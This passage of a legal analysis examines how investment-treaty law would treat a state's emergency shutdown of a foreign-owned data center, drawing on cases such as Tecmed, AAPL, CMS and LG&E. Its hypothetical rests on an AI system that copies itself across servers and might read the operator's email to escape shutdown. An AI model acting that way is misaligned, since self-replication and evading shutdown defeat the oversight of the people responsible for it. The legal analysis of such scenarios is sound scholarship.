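Tribunals have limited the doctrine. In Tecmed v. Mexico (2003), Mexico refused to renew the permit for a Spanish company's landfill. The tribunal found that officials had mostly responded to local protests, that there was no real emergency, and that closing the site permanently was disproportionate to the company's minor violations. It held that Mexico had expropriated the landfill. If officials in state B had shut the data center because voters were angry about AI, the operator would cite Tecmed.

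The police powers doctrine also offers little protection to a state that takes the property for itself. Costa Rica took a large American-owned estate to protect its wildlife, and in Santa Elena v. Costa Rica (2000) the tribunal held that the environmental purpose did not affect the state's duty to pay compensation.

Many recent treaties include a version of the police powers doctrine. The American model treaty of 2004, for example, provides that non-discriminatory regulation to protect public health, safety or the environment is an indirect expropriation only in rare circumstances. The Bahrain treaty follows a 1994 model and has no such provision, so Bahrain would have to persuade the tribunal that the doctrine applies anyway.

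Police powers would most clearly defeat the expropriation claim if state B had shut every site running the dangerous system, had credible evidence of the danger, and let each site reopen once the danger passed. The first 45 days of the shutdown fit this description reasonably well. The remaining 75 days would need a separate explanation, such as that officials were still checking for remaining copies of the system.

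If state B succeeds on police powers, it doesn't need an emergency defense to the expropriation claim. But the operator can still argue that the same shutdown was unfair or discriminatory. State B would need no emergency defense only if it defeated those claims too, as Uruguay did against Philip Morris.

The dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, may become the first test of these arguments in a technology emergency. The Dutch government issued an emergency order against the company on national security grounds, citing serious governance failings and the need to keep crucial technology in Europe. Lightfoot and colleagues report that Nexperia was threatening an $8 billion claim.

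### Fair and equitable treatment

An operator's strongest claim would probably be for a breach of fair and equitable treatment, because that claim doesn't require showing that the operator lost nearly everything. The tribunals in CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra found that Argentina had broken this promise but rejected the expropriation claims. Lightfoot and colleagues report that nearly 95% of investment treaties contain the promise in some form.

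Some treaties tie the promise to the minimum standard of treatment that customary international law gives all foreigners, under which an investor usually has to prove serious misconduct. The majority in S.D. Myers, for example, asked whether Canada had acted so unjustly or arbitrarily that its conduct was unacceptable from an international perspective. The Bahrain treaty instead treats international law's requirements as the least a state must provide, so a tribunal could require more.

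The operator's first complaint, that it got no warning and no reasons, would be weaker than it sounds. In Genin v. Estonia (2001), the central bank revoked a bank's license with immediate effect, without formal notice and without inviting the bank to the meeting where it made the decision. The tribunal criticized all of this but found no breach of the treaty, partly because the central bank had serious grounds for acting. Advance notice makes even less sense when officials think an AI system can read the operator's email, because the notice could alert the system. The operator could more reasonably complain if officials still hadn't given reasons a month later.

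The second complaint would be that the state broke its promises. Investors often argue that a government frustrated their "legitimate expectations", and the gas companies won largely because Argentina's laws and licenses had promised them tariffs in dollars. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, suggests that companies that invested before a country had any AI rules could bring such a claim if it later adopted strict ones. That seems too generous to investors, since the absence of a law isn't a promise never to pass one. Quinn Emanuel puts more weight on specific assurances that the investor can show it relied on.

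Few governments would promise never to switch off a dangerous AI system, but a minister might promise a data center ten years of uninterrupted power to win the investment, without anyone considering emergencies. The operator could rely on that promise, though state B would answer that no sensible company would have taken it to cover an AI system copying itself across the servers. The operator's argument would be even weaker if it built the data center after shutdown clauses like the UK's became law.

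The operator's best complaint is that the shutdown did more harm than necessary. In Occidental v. Ecuador (2012), an American oil company had transferred part of its interest in an oil field without the required approval, and Ecuador responded by terminating the whole contract. The tribunal agreed that the company was at fault but found the penalty disproportionate, and therefore unfair. It reduced the damages by a quarter because of the company's conduct. An operator that had ignored a safety rule could similarly argue that a shutdown was a disproportionate penalty.

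In state B, the operator might argue that officials could have isolated the infected servers or allowed an hour for an orderly shutdown. An hour could be far too long if the system was copying itself to other sites, and tribunals tend to give officials some leeway for decisions made during a crisis. The operator could more easily show that keeping the power off for 75 days after the danger had passed was disproportionate, especially if officials never went back to check.

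### Discrimination and broken contracts

If state B closed only foreign-owned data centers, the operator could invoke two further promises. National treatment requires the state to treat foreign investors no worse than its own in similar situations. Most-favored-nation treatment requires it to treat them no worse than investors from any other country.

S.D. Myers won its national treatment claim. Canada's export ban applied to everyone, but the tribunal found that its main effect was to protect Canadian waste companies, which had lobbied for it. The tribunal accepted that Canada had a legitimate interest in keeping its own waste industry, but said it could have used subsidies or government contracts instead.

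In a data-center case, the parties would argue about which sites were in a similar situation. If the dangerous system was running only in foreign-owned data centers, state B could close them and leave the others alone. If it was also running in a domestic data center that stayed open, state B would need a good reason for the difference. It might say that the domestic operator let inspectors in and the foreign one refused. A government might also close only the sites owned by companies from a rival state because it considers the owner's nationality part of the danger. An owner from that state could then compare its treatment with that of other foreign owners.

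The Bahrain treaty lets each country list sectors to exempt from these equal-treatment promises. Neither list includes data centers. Bahrain's list includes television, fisheries, air transport and land ownership, and the American list includes atomic energy and the landing of submarine cables.

The operator may also have contracts with the state for land or electricity. Breaking a contract does not normally break a treaty, but some treaties have an umbrella clause, in which the state promises to honor its obligations to investors. Tribunals disagree about when this clause makes a broken contract a breach of the treaty. In SGS v. Pakistan (2003), the tribunal refused to treat every broken contract as a breach of the treaty. In SGS v. Philippines (2004), the tribunal accepted that a state could break the treaty by failing to pay its debts under a contract, but told SGS to have the amount settled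 first in the courts named in the contract.

CMS won its claim under the umbrella clause in the US–Argentina treaty, but an annulment committee struck down that part of the award in 2007 because the tribunal had not explained how CMS, a minority shareholder, could enforce obligations that Argentina owed to the gas company. A foreign parent could face the same objection if its local subsidiary had signed the power contract. The contract might also allow the supplier to cut the power in an emergency, in which case doing so would not be a breach.

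The Bahrain treaty's promises on treatment don't include an umbrella clause, but Article 9 lets an investor bring a dispute over an "investment agreement". This is a written agreement in which national authorities grant rights over assets they control, and which the investor relied on when it invested. A lease of government land for a data center would probably count. A deal with a city would not, because the definition covers only national authorities.

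### When someone else does the damage

If the attack on a data center did not come from the host state, the operator would rely on full protection and security, a promise to take reasonable care to protect an investment from harm. In March 2026 the drones came from another country, and in a future case the attacker might be an AI system running elsewhere.

The leading case is AAPL v. Sri Lanka (1990), the first investment-treaty award at ICSID. AAPL, a Hong Kong company, owned part of a shrimp farm in an area where Tamil rebels were active. In January 1987, Sri Lankan forces launched an operation there. By its end, the farm was in ruins and more than twenty of its workers were dead. AAPL argued that Sri Lanka was liable regardless of who was to blame.

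The tribunal rejected this and asked whether the government had taken reasonable precautions. It had not, because before sending in troops, officials never asked the company to remove the farm staff they suspected of helping the rebels. The company claimed $8 million and received $460,000, according to *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

The shrimp farm case is fairly similar to an AI shutdown. Officials who suspect a particular system on particular servers could ask the operator to delete it before they cut power to the whole site. That would be sensible only if the warning didn't give the system time to escape. A warning to the shrimp farm could likewise have tipped off the rebels.

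In AMT v. Zaire (1997), soldiers had looted an American-owned battery factory in Kinshasa in 1991 and 1993. The tribunal found that the soldiers had not been acting as an army under orders, but held Zaire liable because it had done nothing to protect the factory. Zaire objected that it had treated its own companies just as badly. The tribunal rejected this defense because the promise of protection doesn't depend on how the state treats anyone else.

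A state may also have to remedy harm after it occurs. The Wena tribunal found no proof that Egyptian police had taken part in seizing the hotels, but it still held Egypt liable for failing to prevent the seizure or reverse it immediately (ICSID, 2002).

The level of care a state can reasonably be expected to take depends partly on its capacity. In Pantechniki v. Albania (2009), rioters looted a Greek contractor's site while public order was collapsing across the country. The sole arbitrator took Albania's limited resources into account and rejected the claim. Amazon would probably face the same problem if it argued that Bahrain should have stopped an Iranian drone. A claim about how the authorities handled the fire or the power supply afterwards might have a better chance.

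It is less certain whether the promise covers digital attacks. Lightfoot and colleagues think a state could break it by failing to take reasonable measures against a cyberattack. Other lawyers and several tribunals limit it to physical protection, and the 2004 US model treaty refers only to police protection. The operator would have a stronger claim if an AI system had physically ruined the hardware, for example by switching off the cooling.

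If the system escaped from a laboratory in state B, and regulators there knew for a week before it reached the operator's servers but warned nobody, the operator could argue that state B failed to take even basic care. But if the system started on the operator's own servers, state B would reply that the operator was in a better position to stop it. The duty of care can also push a government toward a shutdown, because a state that leaves an infected data center running to avoid a claim from its owner could face a claim from the foreign company next door.

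### Emergency-loss clauses

Many treaties have a clause on losses from war or other emergencies. *Investment Protection in Times of Armed Conflict* (Schreuer, 2023) distinguishes compensation-for-losses clauses, which normally promise only equal treatment, from extended war clauses, which also require the state to pay for certain losses. Article 4 of the Bahrain treaty makes both promises.

Article 4 covers losses owing to war, unrest, a "state of national emergency" or similar events. The treaty does not define a national emergency or expressly require the government to declare one. An AI system spreading through the country's data centers could well qualify, at least as a similar event. To use the clause, however, the operator has to say that there was an emergency, which is also what the state wants to prove. The operator can argue this in the alternative, but it is still an awkward argument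 to make.

The first paragraph of the article requires equal treatment in any measure relating to these losses. If Bahrain compensated its own data-center companies after an emergency, it would have to treat American owners just as well. This paragraph would not entitle those owners to anything if Bahrain compensated nobody.

Under the second paragraph, Bahrain must restore the property or pay for it in two situations:

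- its forces or authorities requisitioned all or part of the investment;
- its forces or authorities destroyed all or part of the investment, and the destruction was "not required by the necessity of the situation".

The State Department's commentary calls this an "unconditional obligation". The article makes no exception for necessity, at least for requisition. A government that takes over a data center to study a dangerous system therefore has to pay, even if it has excellent reasons for doing so.

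Leeds Beckett University's analysis of the Amazon strikes concludes that Bahrain would have to pay only if it caused or contributed to the damage. The treaty is narrower than "contributed" suggests, because Bahrain's own forces or authorities must have carried out the destruction. If Bahrain only failed to stop the drones, Amazon would have to rely instead on the treaty's guarantee of full protection and security.

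A claim for destruction depends on whether the destruction was necessary, and AAPL shows how hard it can be for an investor to prove that it was not. The company relied on a similar clause in the British treaty with Sri Lanka. The tribunal required it to prove that government forces had destroyed the farm, that they had done so outside combat and that they could reasonably have avoided it. The law report *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd v. Republic of Sri Lanka* (2021) records that there was no conclusive evidence of who had caused the damage. AAPL therefore lost on this clause and won only because the government had taken poor precautions.

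The operator in state B would find it easier to prove who did the damage, since officials cut the power themselves. It would have more trouble proving that the officials could have avoided ruining the hardware, because the government would hold much of the evidence about the threat. If the AAPL test applied, the operator would need to show that an orderly shutdown was reasonably possible. This is less demanding than what the state must show to establish customary necessity, which is that its measure was the only way to protect an essential interest.

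Under one British treaty, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1992), the state must pay if the destruction did not happen in combat or "was not required by the necessity of the situation". Officials who wreck servers are not normally in combat, so the "or", read literally, would normally make the state pay even if the destruction was necessary. The AAPL tribunal read a similar clause differently, requiring the investor to prove both that the destruction did not happen in combat and that it was not necessary. Later tribunals aren't bound by AAPL, so an operator covered by a British-style treaty has good reason to argue for the literal reading.

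In Strabag v. Libya (2020), an Austrian construction company had lost equipment and facilities during the 2011 uprising. The two sides disputed what military necessity meant and who had to prove it. Libya also argued that the emergency-loss clause displaced the treaty's other promises in wartime. The tribunal held Libya liable under the clause for some of the property and separately considered the claim for failure to protect.

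The Bahrain treaty would probably produce these results:

| What the government does in an emergency | Must it pay under Article 4(2)? |
|---|---|
| Takes over the servers so its own experts can study the AI system | Yes |
| Ruins the servers when it could have shut them down safely | Yes |
| Ruins the servers because nothing else would stop the system in time | No |
| Cuts the power and leaves the servers intact | Probably not |
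| Fails to stop another country's attack | No |

The fourth row is the most likely kind of shutdown, and neither of the two duties to pay clearly covers it. Officials who cut the power have not requisitioned the data center, because they have not taken it for the state's use. They haven't destroyed it either, if it works again once the power returns. The drafters seem to have had in mind soldiers taking over or blowing up buildings. An operator could argue that sealing the premises for months is a kind of requisition, but that would stretch the meaning of the word.

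In state B's shutdown, the $300 million of hardware could therefore come under a clause like Bahrain's, but the $132 million of lost income probably would not. The operator could still claim that income by proving that the shutdown was unfair or discriminatory. In CMS, Argentina relied on its treaty's emergency-loss clause, which promised only equal treatment, but the tribunal held that the clause did not take away the investor's other rights. Of the lost income, the operator would have the best chance of recovering the $82 million it lost after day 45.

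## Why did tribunals split on customary necessity after Argentina's crisis?

If the operator proves that the shutdown broke a treaty promise, state B can plead customary necessity. Tribunals have examined this defense most closely in American gas companies' claims against Argentina, and they disagreed about almost every part of it.

### From the dollar peg to the emergency law

In 1991 Argentina tried to end years of high inflation by fixing its currency to the dollar, soon at one peso to one dollar. The next year it split the state gas monopoly into two pipeline companies and eight distributors, and sold most of the shares. ICSID's *Award* (2005) in the CMS case describes the terms that attracted foreign buyers. The companies would calculate their tariffs in dollars, convert them to pesos for billing, and adjust them every six months in line with American producer prices. CMS began buying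 shares in one of the pipeline companies, TGN, in 1995. LG&E, an energy group from Kentucky, bought stakes in three distributors in 1997 and 1999.

Argentina's recession began in the third quarter of 1998, according to the LG&E ruling, ICSID's *Decision on Liability* (2006). Prices were falling in Argentina and rising in the United States, so the promised adjustments would have raised gas bills during the recession. In January 2000 the gas companies agreed to postpone that month's increase for six months, with interest. In July they agreed to wait until mid-2002, also with interest. A court suspended the second agreement in August, and the companies never got the increases.

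By late 2001 Argentines feared that the government would default on its debt and seize their savings, so they rushed to empty their accounts. The government restricted withdrawals on December 1. Protests and looting followed, dozens of people died, and President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on December 20. Several successors served briefly before Eduardo Duhalde took office on January 1, 2002.

Five days later Congress passed the Emergency Law. It ended the peg, converted dollar tariffs into peso tariffs at the old rate of one to one, removed their link to American prices and ordered the renegotiation of public-service contracts. A dollar soon cost about 3.6 pesos, so a tariff that had brought in $1 now brought in about 28 cents. If the companies had kept their dollar tariffs, their customers would have suffered instead. The CMS tribunal thought the peso price of transporting gas would have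 more than tripled.

### The conditions in Article 25

Under Article 25, a state may not plead necessity unless it meets all six conditions, and it is not the sole judge of whether it has.

The measure must protect an essential interest, which doesn't have to be the state's survival. Roberto Ago, who drafted an earlier version of the rule, also counted economic and ecological interests.

That interest must face a grave and imminent peril. The state has to show that the danger was real and close, not just conceivable. But under the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), it can rely on the evidence reasonably available at the time, even if some doubt remains about what would have happened.

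The measure must be the only way to protect the interest. According to the commentary, the plea fails if the state had other lawful means, even if they were more expensive or less convenient. The commission's best-known example of a measure that would have qualified is Britain's response to the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and leaked a huge amount of oil. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, but only after salvage attempts had failed.

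The measure must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. Under a bilateral investment treaty, the obligation is owed to the investor's home state.

A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation it breached rules out that plea. Some humanitarian rules on armed conflict rule it out because states wrote them for emergencies.

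Finally, the state must not have contributed to the emergency. If any contribution counted, almost every plea would fail, so the commentary limits this condition to contributions that are "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral".

States rarely meet all six conditions for necessity. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube, and Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared ecological damage. In Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that protecting the environment was an essential interest but rejected Hungary's plea. The court found that the danger was too uncertain and distant, that Hungary had other ways to deal with it, and that Hungary had helped bring about the situation.

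### The four rulings

Tribunals applied the conditions for customary necessity to Argentina in four gas cases. The claimants included Enron, which held about 35% of a pipeline company, and Sempra, a Californian energy company that had invested in two distributors.

| | CMS (2005) | LG&E (2006) | Enron (2007) | Sempra (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | Possibly, but the crisis was not grave enough | Yes | No, because the state's existence was not at risk | No, for the same reason |
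| Grave and imminent peril | Enough to justify action, but not a breach | Yes | No, because events were still manageable | No, for the same reason |
| Only way | No | Yes | No | No |
| Serious harm to others' essential interests | No | No | Yes, to the investor's | Yes, to the investor's |
| Plea excluded by the treaty | Yes, unless the crisis was catastrophic | No | Not outright, but the tribunal allowed it little room | Same as Enron |
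| Substantial contribution by Argentina | Yes | Not proven | Yes | Yes |
| Main evidence | Conflicting economists, decades of government policy, crises in other countries | Bank withdrawals, poverty, riots, speed of the collapse | Crises in other countries, mixed causes | Orderly change of presidents, crises in other countries, mixed causes |
| Sum awarded, before interest | $133.2 million | None in this decision | $106.2 million | About $128 million |

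*Argentina again condemned by an ICSID Tribunal* (2007), a note by the Argentine law firm Marval, also includes the Enron figure. Annulment committees later set aside the Enron and Sempra awards, as Mondaq reports. The LG&E tribunal set its damages in a separate award in 2007.

CMS and LG&E are the best pair to compare because the two tribunals heard almost the same case. Both applied the 1991 treaty to the same Emergency Law and loss of dollar tariffs. In both cases, Anne-Marie Slaughter gave expert evidence for Argentina and José Alvarez for the investors. The hearings on the merits were about five months apart. One company transported gas and the other distributed it, but neither tribunal's reasoning on necessity depends on that difference.

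The tribunals even shared some arbitrators. Argentina appointed Francisco Rezek in both CMS and LG&E, and he joined the ruling against it in CMS and the ruling for it in LG&E. Albert Jan van den Berg, whom LG&E appointed, accepted Argentina's plea in that case and rejected it seven months later in Enron. Neither published a dissent. The count is three to one against Argentina, but the three rulings against it, CMS, Enron and Sempra, are not fully independent of one another, because Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over all three and some of their reasoning is nearly identical.

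Soon after the LG&E decision, Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, asked whether the split was necessary. The question is harder to answer because the LG&E tribunal reached the opposite result on necessity from the CMS tribunal without discussing the earlier ruling.

### How bad does a crisis have to be?

The LG&E tribunal concluded that Argentina's government and the state itself were close to total collapse, and that an economic disaster could be as serious as a military invasion. It found that in the last three months of 2001, the central bank lost $11 billion, or 40% of its liquid reserves, and the banks lost a quarter of their deposits. It also found that unemployment reached almost 25%, nearly half the population was living in poverty, a quarter could not afford enough food, and hospitals ran short of basic supplies.

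The CMS tribunal accepted that the crisis was severe and that the government was right to act against the danger of a total economic collapse. It rejected the investor's argument that nothing very important had happened. But it did not consider the crisis grave enough to excuse a breach. It compared Argentina with other countries in crisis, which had renegotiated or postponed their obligations without abandoning them.

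Both tribunals therefore thought Argentina had been in serious trouble, but they disagreed about how severe a crisis Article 25 requires. The CMS tribunal never said exactly how severe. It allowed that necessity might apply to a crisis likely to end in total breakdown, but then relied on the fact that Argentina's crisis "did not result in total economic and social collapse". This is the weakest part of its reasoning, because Article 25 is about a peril, which means something that has not happened yet, and a government shouldn't lose its defense because it prevented a collapse. The tribunal could have asked how likely a collapse had looked in January 2002.

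The Enron and Sempra tribunals applied an even stricter test, asking whether the crisis had threatened the state's existence, although Article 25 mentions only an essential interest. The LG&E tribunal was inconsistent on this point. It first said that the danger must be to the state's survival, then said a few paragraphs later that an essential interest could be something less. The inconsistency did not affect the result, because the tribunal thought Argentina's survival was at stake.

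The tribunals also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Argentina saw the rapid turnover of presidents as a sign of how close the country had come to chaos, and the LG&E tribunal included it in its account of the emergency. In the Sempra award on ICSID's website, the tribunal counted five presidencies in a few days but saw an "orderly constitutional transition". It made this remark while discussing emergency powers under Argentine law, but it viewed the crisis in much the same way when it applied Article 25.

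The LG&E tribunal excused Argentina for nearly seventeen months, from December 1, 2001, to April 26, 2003. The period began when the government restricted bank withdrawals, five weeks before the Emergency Law, because the emergency was already under way. The tribunal didn't end the period on the law's expiry date, because Argentina kept extending the law and had been under declared emergencies for much of the previous century. Accepting each declaration at face value would have let Argentina decide how long it was excused.

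The end date is harder to defend. The tribunal chose it as the day voters elected Néstor Kirchner president, but Argentina voted on April 27, and Kirchner came second in that round. He became president only because his opponent, Carlos Menem, withdrew from the runoff in May. Witnesses in CMS also described a crisis that was already easing by the end of 2002, which suggests an earlier date. Even if an election shows that politics has returned to normal, it is little evidence that a country can afford to pay for gas in dollars.

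### Did Argentina have another way?

Some of the economists in CMS supported Argentina's measures, while others suggested adopting the dollar outright or paying subsidies directly to the people and industries that needed them. The tribunal declined to say which policy was best, but found that Argentina had more than one option, which was enough to defeat the plea. The Enron and Sempra tribunals reasoned similarly, citing other countries' experience as evidence that governments always have several ways to respond to an economic crisis.

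The main criticism of this approach is that no state could satisfy it in an economic crisis, because economists can always propose another policy. Article 25 requires the act to be the only way to *safeguard* the interest, so an alternative should count only if it would have worked. The CMS tribunal didn't test the alternatives it listed. Argentina could hardly borrow abroad by then, and the LG&E tribunal found that the country had cut social spending per person by 74%, so it is not obvious how it could have paid for large subsidies. An annulment committee later criticized the Enron tribunal for not determining the legal meaning of "only way".

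The CMS tribunal took its strict test from the International Law Commission, which wrote it to stop governments from escaping their obligations whenever keeping them became expensive. The tribunal could also have pointed to a more realistic alternative than subsidies or dollarization. Twice in 2000, the gas companies had agreed to postpone their tariff increases and recover the money later. In 2002 Argentina could have frozen tariffs for a fixed period and negotiated over the arrears, without permanently abolishing the dollar tariffs. The Sempra tribunal made a similar suggestion. This option deserved an answer, although a freeze might have failed because the arrears would have grown very quickly once the peso fell.

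The LG&E tribunal began with a test at least as strict as the one in CMS, quoting a member of the International Law Commission who thought that a state had to exhaust every lawful option, even a much more onerous one. It then found that "an economic recovery package was the only means to respond to the crisis". The tribunal admitted that Argentina could have designed the package in several ways, but thought that any workable version had to cover the whole economy and deal with utility tariffs. Officials had drafted the Emergency Law in six days and had no time to examine thousands of utility contracts individually.

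Much of the disagreement comes from how the tribunals described the measure. If the measure was "an economic recovery plan", Argentina had no alternative, because it had to do something. If it was "ending dollar tariffs for gas companies for good", Argentina had several. The second description is closer to Article 25, which concerns the particular act that broke the obligation. Lack of time is a good reason to excuse a crude law in January 2002, but a weak one a year later, when officials had had plenty of time to look at the contracts.

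State B and the operator could likewise disagree about whether the measure was "stopping the AI system" or "cutting the power for 120 days".

### How much did Argentina contribute, and who had to prove it?

In CMS, Argentina blamed the crisis mostly on foreign causes and the investor blamed it mostly on domestic ones. The tribunal thought both had contributed, as they do in most crises of this kind. It traced the domestic causes to the crisis of the 1980s and to government policy in the 1990s, and found that Argentina's contribution was substantial enough to defeat its necessity defense. The Enron and Sempra tribunals reached the same conclusion, and added that the state was responsible for the combined effect of several administrations.

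These findings are plausible, but the reasoning is thin. In its analysis of necessity, the CMS tribunal did not identify the policies it meant or explain how it separated a substantial contribution from a minor one. Very few economic crises come entirely from abroad, so a tribunal that disqualifies every government whose past policies made a crisis worse will disqualify nearly all of them. The investors' position was also slightly awkward, because the gas companies had relied on dollar tariffs when they invested, and the dollar peg is one of the policies that economists most often blame for the crisis.

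The LG&E tribunal reached the opposite result. It held that the investors had "not proved that Argentina has contributed" to the crisis, and that the record contained no serious evidence that it had. This is the most criticized part of the decision. Since a state normally has to prove its own defense, Argentina should have had to show that it hadn't contributed substantially. The tribunal reasoned similarly about the tariff freeze, which it accepted partly because the investors had given no reason to think that a freeze would not help.

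The tribunal gave no argument for putting the burden of proof on the investors, but a state could defend that approach from the wording of Article 25. The last two conditions appear in a separate paragraph, as situations in which a state may not plead necessity "in any case", so they could be read as exceptions that the investor has to prove. It is also hard for a government to prove that it did not cause something, especially when the supposed causes go back twenty years.

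The tribunal's own account of the facts also contains some evidence that Argentina contributed to the crisis. The tribunal noted that by the end of the 1990s many economists considered the peso overvalued and expected the peg to fail, and that de la Rúa's government tried to keep the peg anyway. This might not amount to a substantial contribution, but the tribunal should have discussed it. Instead, it gave Argentina credit for trying to slow the crisis down, though a government's efforts during an emergency are little evidence of whether it caused the emergency.

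The burden of proof probably mattered less in CMS than in LG&E, where it may have decided whether Argentina met this condition. The CMS tribunal was persuaded that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, so Argentina would have lost on this condition whoever had to prove it.

### Whose interests count?

The tribunals disagreed less openly about the condition that protects other states. The CMS and LG&E tribunals found that the Emergency Law had not seriously harmed any essential interest of the United States or the international community. That seems right, since losses at a few gas companies did not endanger the United States.

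The Enron and Sempra tribunals added investors' interests to this condition, on the theory that investors are the real beneficiaries of an investment treaty. They concluded that accepting Argentina's plea would seriously impair those interests. The text of the condition does not support this reading, because it mentions only states and the international community. Counting investors' interests would also make the defense nearly useless, since an investor with a claim worth bringing has nearly always suffered a serious loss. Two years earlier, the CMS tribunal had remarked that the treaty's protection was essential to investors, but it considered only the states' interests when deciding this condition.

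The CMS tribunal reasoned that the treaty ruled out the necessity plea except in a catastrophe, because states sign investment treaties to protect investors in difficult times. The LG&E tribunal thought the treaty allowed the plea, because Article XI of the treaty provided for emergencies. The CMS argument would be more persuasive for a treaty without such a provision.

### Which ruling carries more weight?

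CMS is the safer precedent on the text of Article 25 alone. Its result follows from the commission's strict wording even if parts of its reasoning are weak, while the LG&E tribunal relaxed the "only way" condition and put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The LG&E tribunal also rested its decision mainly on Article XI, and said that its Article 25 analysis did not establish Argentina's defense by itself but only supported its conclusion under the treaty. LG&E would therefore be of limited help to a state whose treaty has no security clause.

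Later tribunals remained divided. Two of them considered claims over water companies in and around Buenos Aires that had suffered from the same Emergency Law. The treaties in these cases had no equivalent of Article XI, so Argentina had to rely on customary necessity. In Suez v. Argentina (2010), the tribunal rejected the plea because Argentina had other options and had contributed to the crisis. In Urbaser v. Argentina (2016), the tribunal accepted it. Most tribunals that have ruled on Argentina's customary plea have rejected it, as the CMS tribunal did, but Urbaser shows that a state can succeed with the plea under Article 25 even without a security clause.

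## Is a treaty's essential-security clause a different defense from customary necessity?

In the water cases, Argentina could plead only customary necessity. The American gas companies sued under a treaty that also had a security clause, Article XI. Under that article, the treaty "shall not preclude" either state from applying measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order", for carrying out its obligations on international peace and security, or for "the protection of its own essential security interests". The one-sentence clause doesn't define "necessary" or "essential security interests", or include any of the six conditions in Article 25.

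An essential-security clause is a different defense from customary necessity. If the clause covers a measure, the treaty doesn't prohibit that measure, so there is no breach. Customary necessity matters only once there is a breach, which the state asks the tribunal to excuse. Similarly, an ambulance driver on an emergency call doesn't break a speed limit that exempts ambulances, but a father who speeds to the hospital with an injured child does break it and has to ask a judge to excuse him.

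If the clause stands on its own, the state doesn't have to show that its measure was the only way to deal with the danger, and the wording doesn't require it to show that it had no part in causing the danger. The state can also rely on public order, which Article 25 doesn't mention. The Argentine Republic's *Application for Annulment and Request for Stay of Enforcement of Arbitral Award*, filed in the CMS case in 2005, gives one party's account of how a gas tariff could be connected to public order. The government described riots that killed thirty civilians in one day and protesters who broke into the Congress building and set fire to the furniture. It argued that gas bills three or four times as high would have been impossible to collect, since 60% of the poorest fifth of households fell behind on their utility bills even at the peso rates.

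Most investment treaties have no essential-security clause. Desierto's *Necessity and "Supplementary Means of Interpretation" for Non-Precluded Measures* cites a survey that found such clauses in just over 200 bilateral investment treaties. Article 14 of the US-Bahrain treaty is one example, though it doesn't cover public order.

### Three ways to read the clause

Kurtz (2008), in *Adjudging the Exceptional at International Law*, distinguishes three ways to read an essential-security clause. A tribunal can read the customary conditions into the clause, treat the clause as replacing custom, or apply the clause first and turn to custom only if the clause doesn't cover the measure.

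The tribunals in CMS, Enron and Sempra read the conditions of customary necessity into Article XI. There is a decent argument for this, since the treaty doesn't define "necessary" and international lawyers had spent decades working out when necessity excuses a state from an obligation. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also requires interpreters to take account of relevant rules of international law. The Sempra tribunal added that the two states had signed the treaty to protect investors in hard times, so an exception that was easy to invoke would defeat its purpose.

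The investors' lawyers also relied on other parts of the treaty. Article X preserves any better treatment that international law gives an investor, and Article II makes international law the minimum standard. The lawyers argued that if Argentina could escape liability more easily under Article XI than under custom, investors would have less protection with the treaty than without it. Enron's lawyers added that Article XI had a purpose even if it added nothing to custom, because without it a tribunal might have held that the treaty ruled out the necessity plea altogether.

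In a 2008 paper, José Alvarez, who was the investors' expert in CMS and LG&E, and Kathryn Khamsi argued from the history of the American treaty program that the American drafters' intentions should count for a lot. They noted that the United States wrote the model text and took an "uncompromising" line in negotiations, and that nobody had produced evidence that Argentina understood the treaty differently. Kurtz replies that these treaties are like standard-form contracts, which a strong party offers to a weaker one, and that the weaker party's silence doesn't prove it shared all the stronger party's aims. Argentina may have wanted mainly to show lenders and investors that its economic policy had changed.

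William Burke-White and Andreas von Staden treat the clause as a special rule that takes priority over the general one. States can contract out of most customary law, and the International Law Commission accepted in Article 55 of its articles on state responsibility that special rules prevail over them. Burke-White, who testified for Argentina in Sempra, described the treaty as a bargain in which the two governments gave investors more protection than custom did and in return kept more freedom to deal with threats to national security. On this view, a tribunal that adds the customary conditions to the clause takes away that added freedom. The treaty's text strongly supports the argument, but the Sempra tribunal saw no evidence that the two governments had intended such a bargain.

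Kurtz distinguishes two ways of treating the essential-security clause as a special rule. One keeps customary necessity as a fallback, and the other excludes it completely. Under the second, a state whose clause doesn't cover the measure can't rely on customary necessity instead.

The annulment committee in CMS preferred that a tribunal first ask whether the measure would otherwise breach the treaty and whether Article XI covers it. If Article XI covers the measure, the case ends without reaching customary necessity, because Article 25 excuses only acts that are "not in conformity with an international obligation". If Article XI doesn't cover it, the state can still plead customary necessity. Kurtz finds this reading the most convincing, and it fits the wording of both texts best.

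It also answers the argument from Articles II and X reasonably well. Article XI limits only what the treaty forbids, so it doesn't take away an investor's separate rights under customary law. The investor does lose the easy route to arbitration for those rights, which matters, but the treaty created that route.

Under this order, a state that fails under the treaty clause can still plead customary necessity. This will seldom help, because the customary conditions are much stricter, but custom protects any essential interest, while Article XI protects only essential security interests and public order. Britain, for example, bombed the Torrey Canyon to protect its coast from oil, and a government in that position might find it easier to show that a clean coast is an essential interest than that it is a security interest.

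### Why one award survived and two did not

All three tribunals that read the customary conditions into Article XI took roughly the same approach, which may have been a mistake. Argentina asked annulment committees to set all three awards aside. It succeeded completely in Sempra and on the main points in Enron, but it still owed CMS the full $133.2 million.

An error of law alone isn't enough for annulment, so Argentina had to show that each tribunal had "manifestly exceeded its powers" or failed to give reasons. Annulment committees have long held that a tribunal exceeds its powers if it fails to apply the law that governs the dispute, but not if it misapplies it. The three Argentine decisions depended on this distinction.

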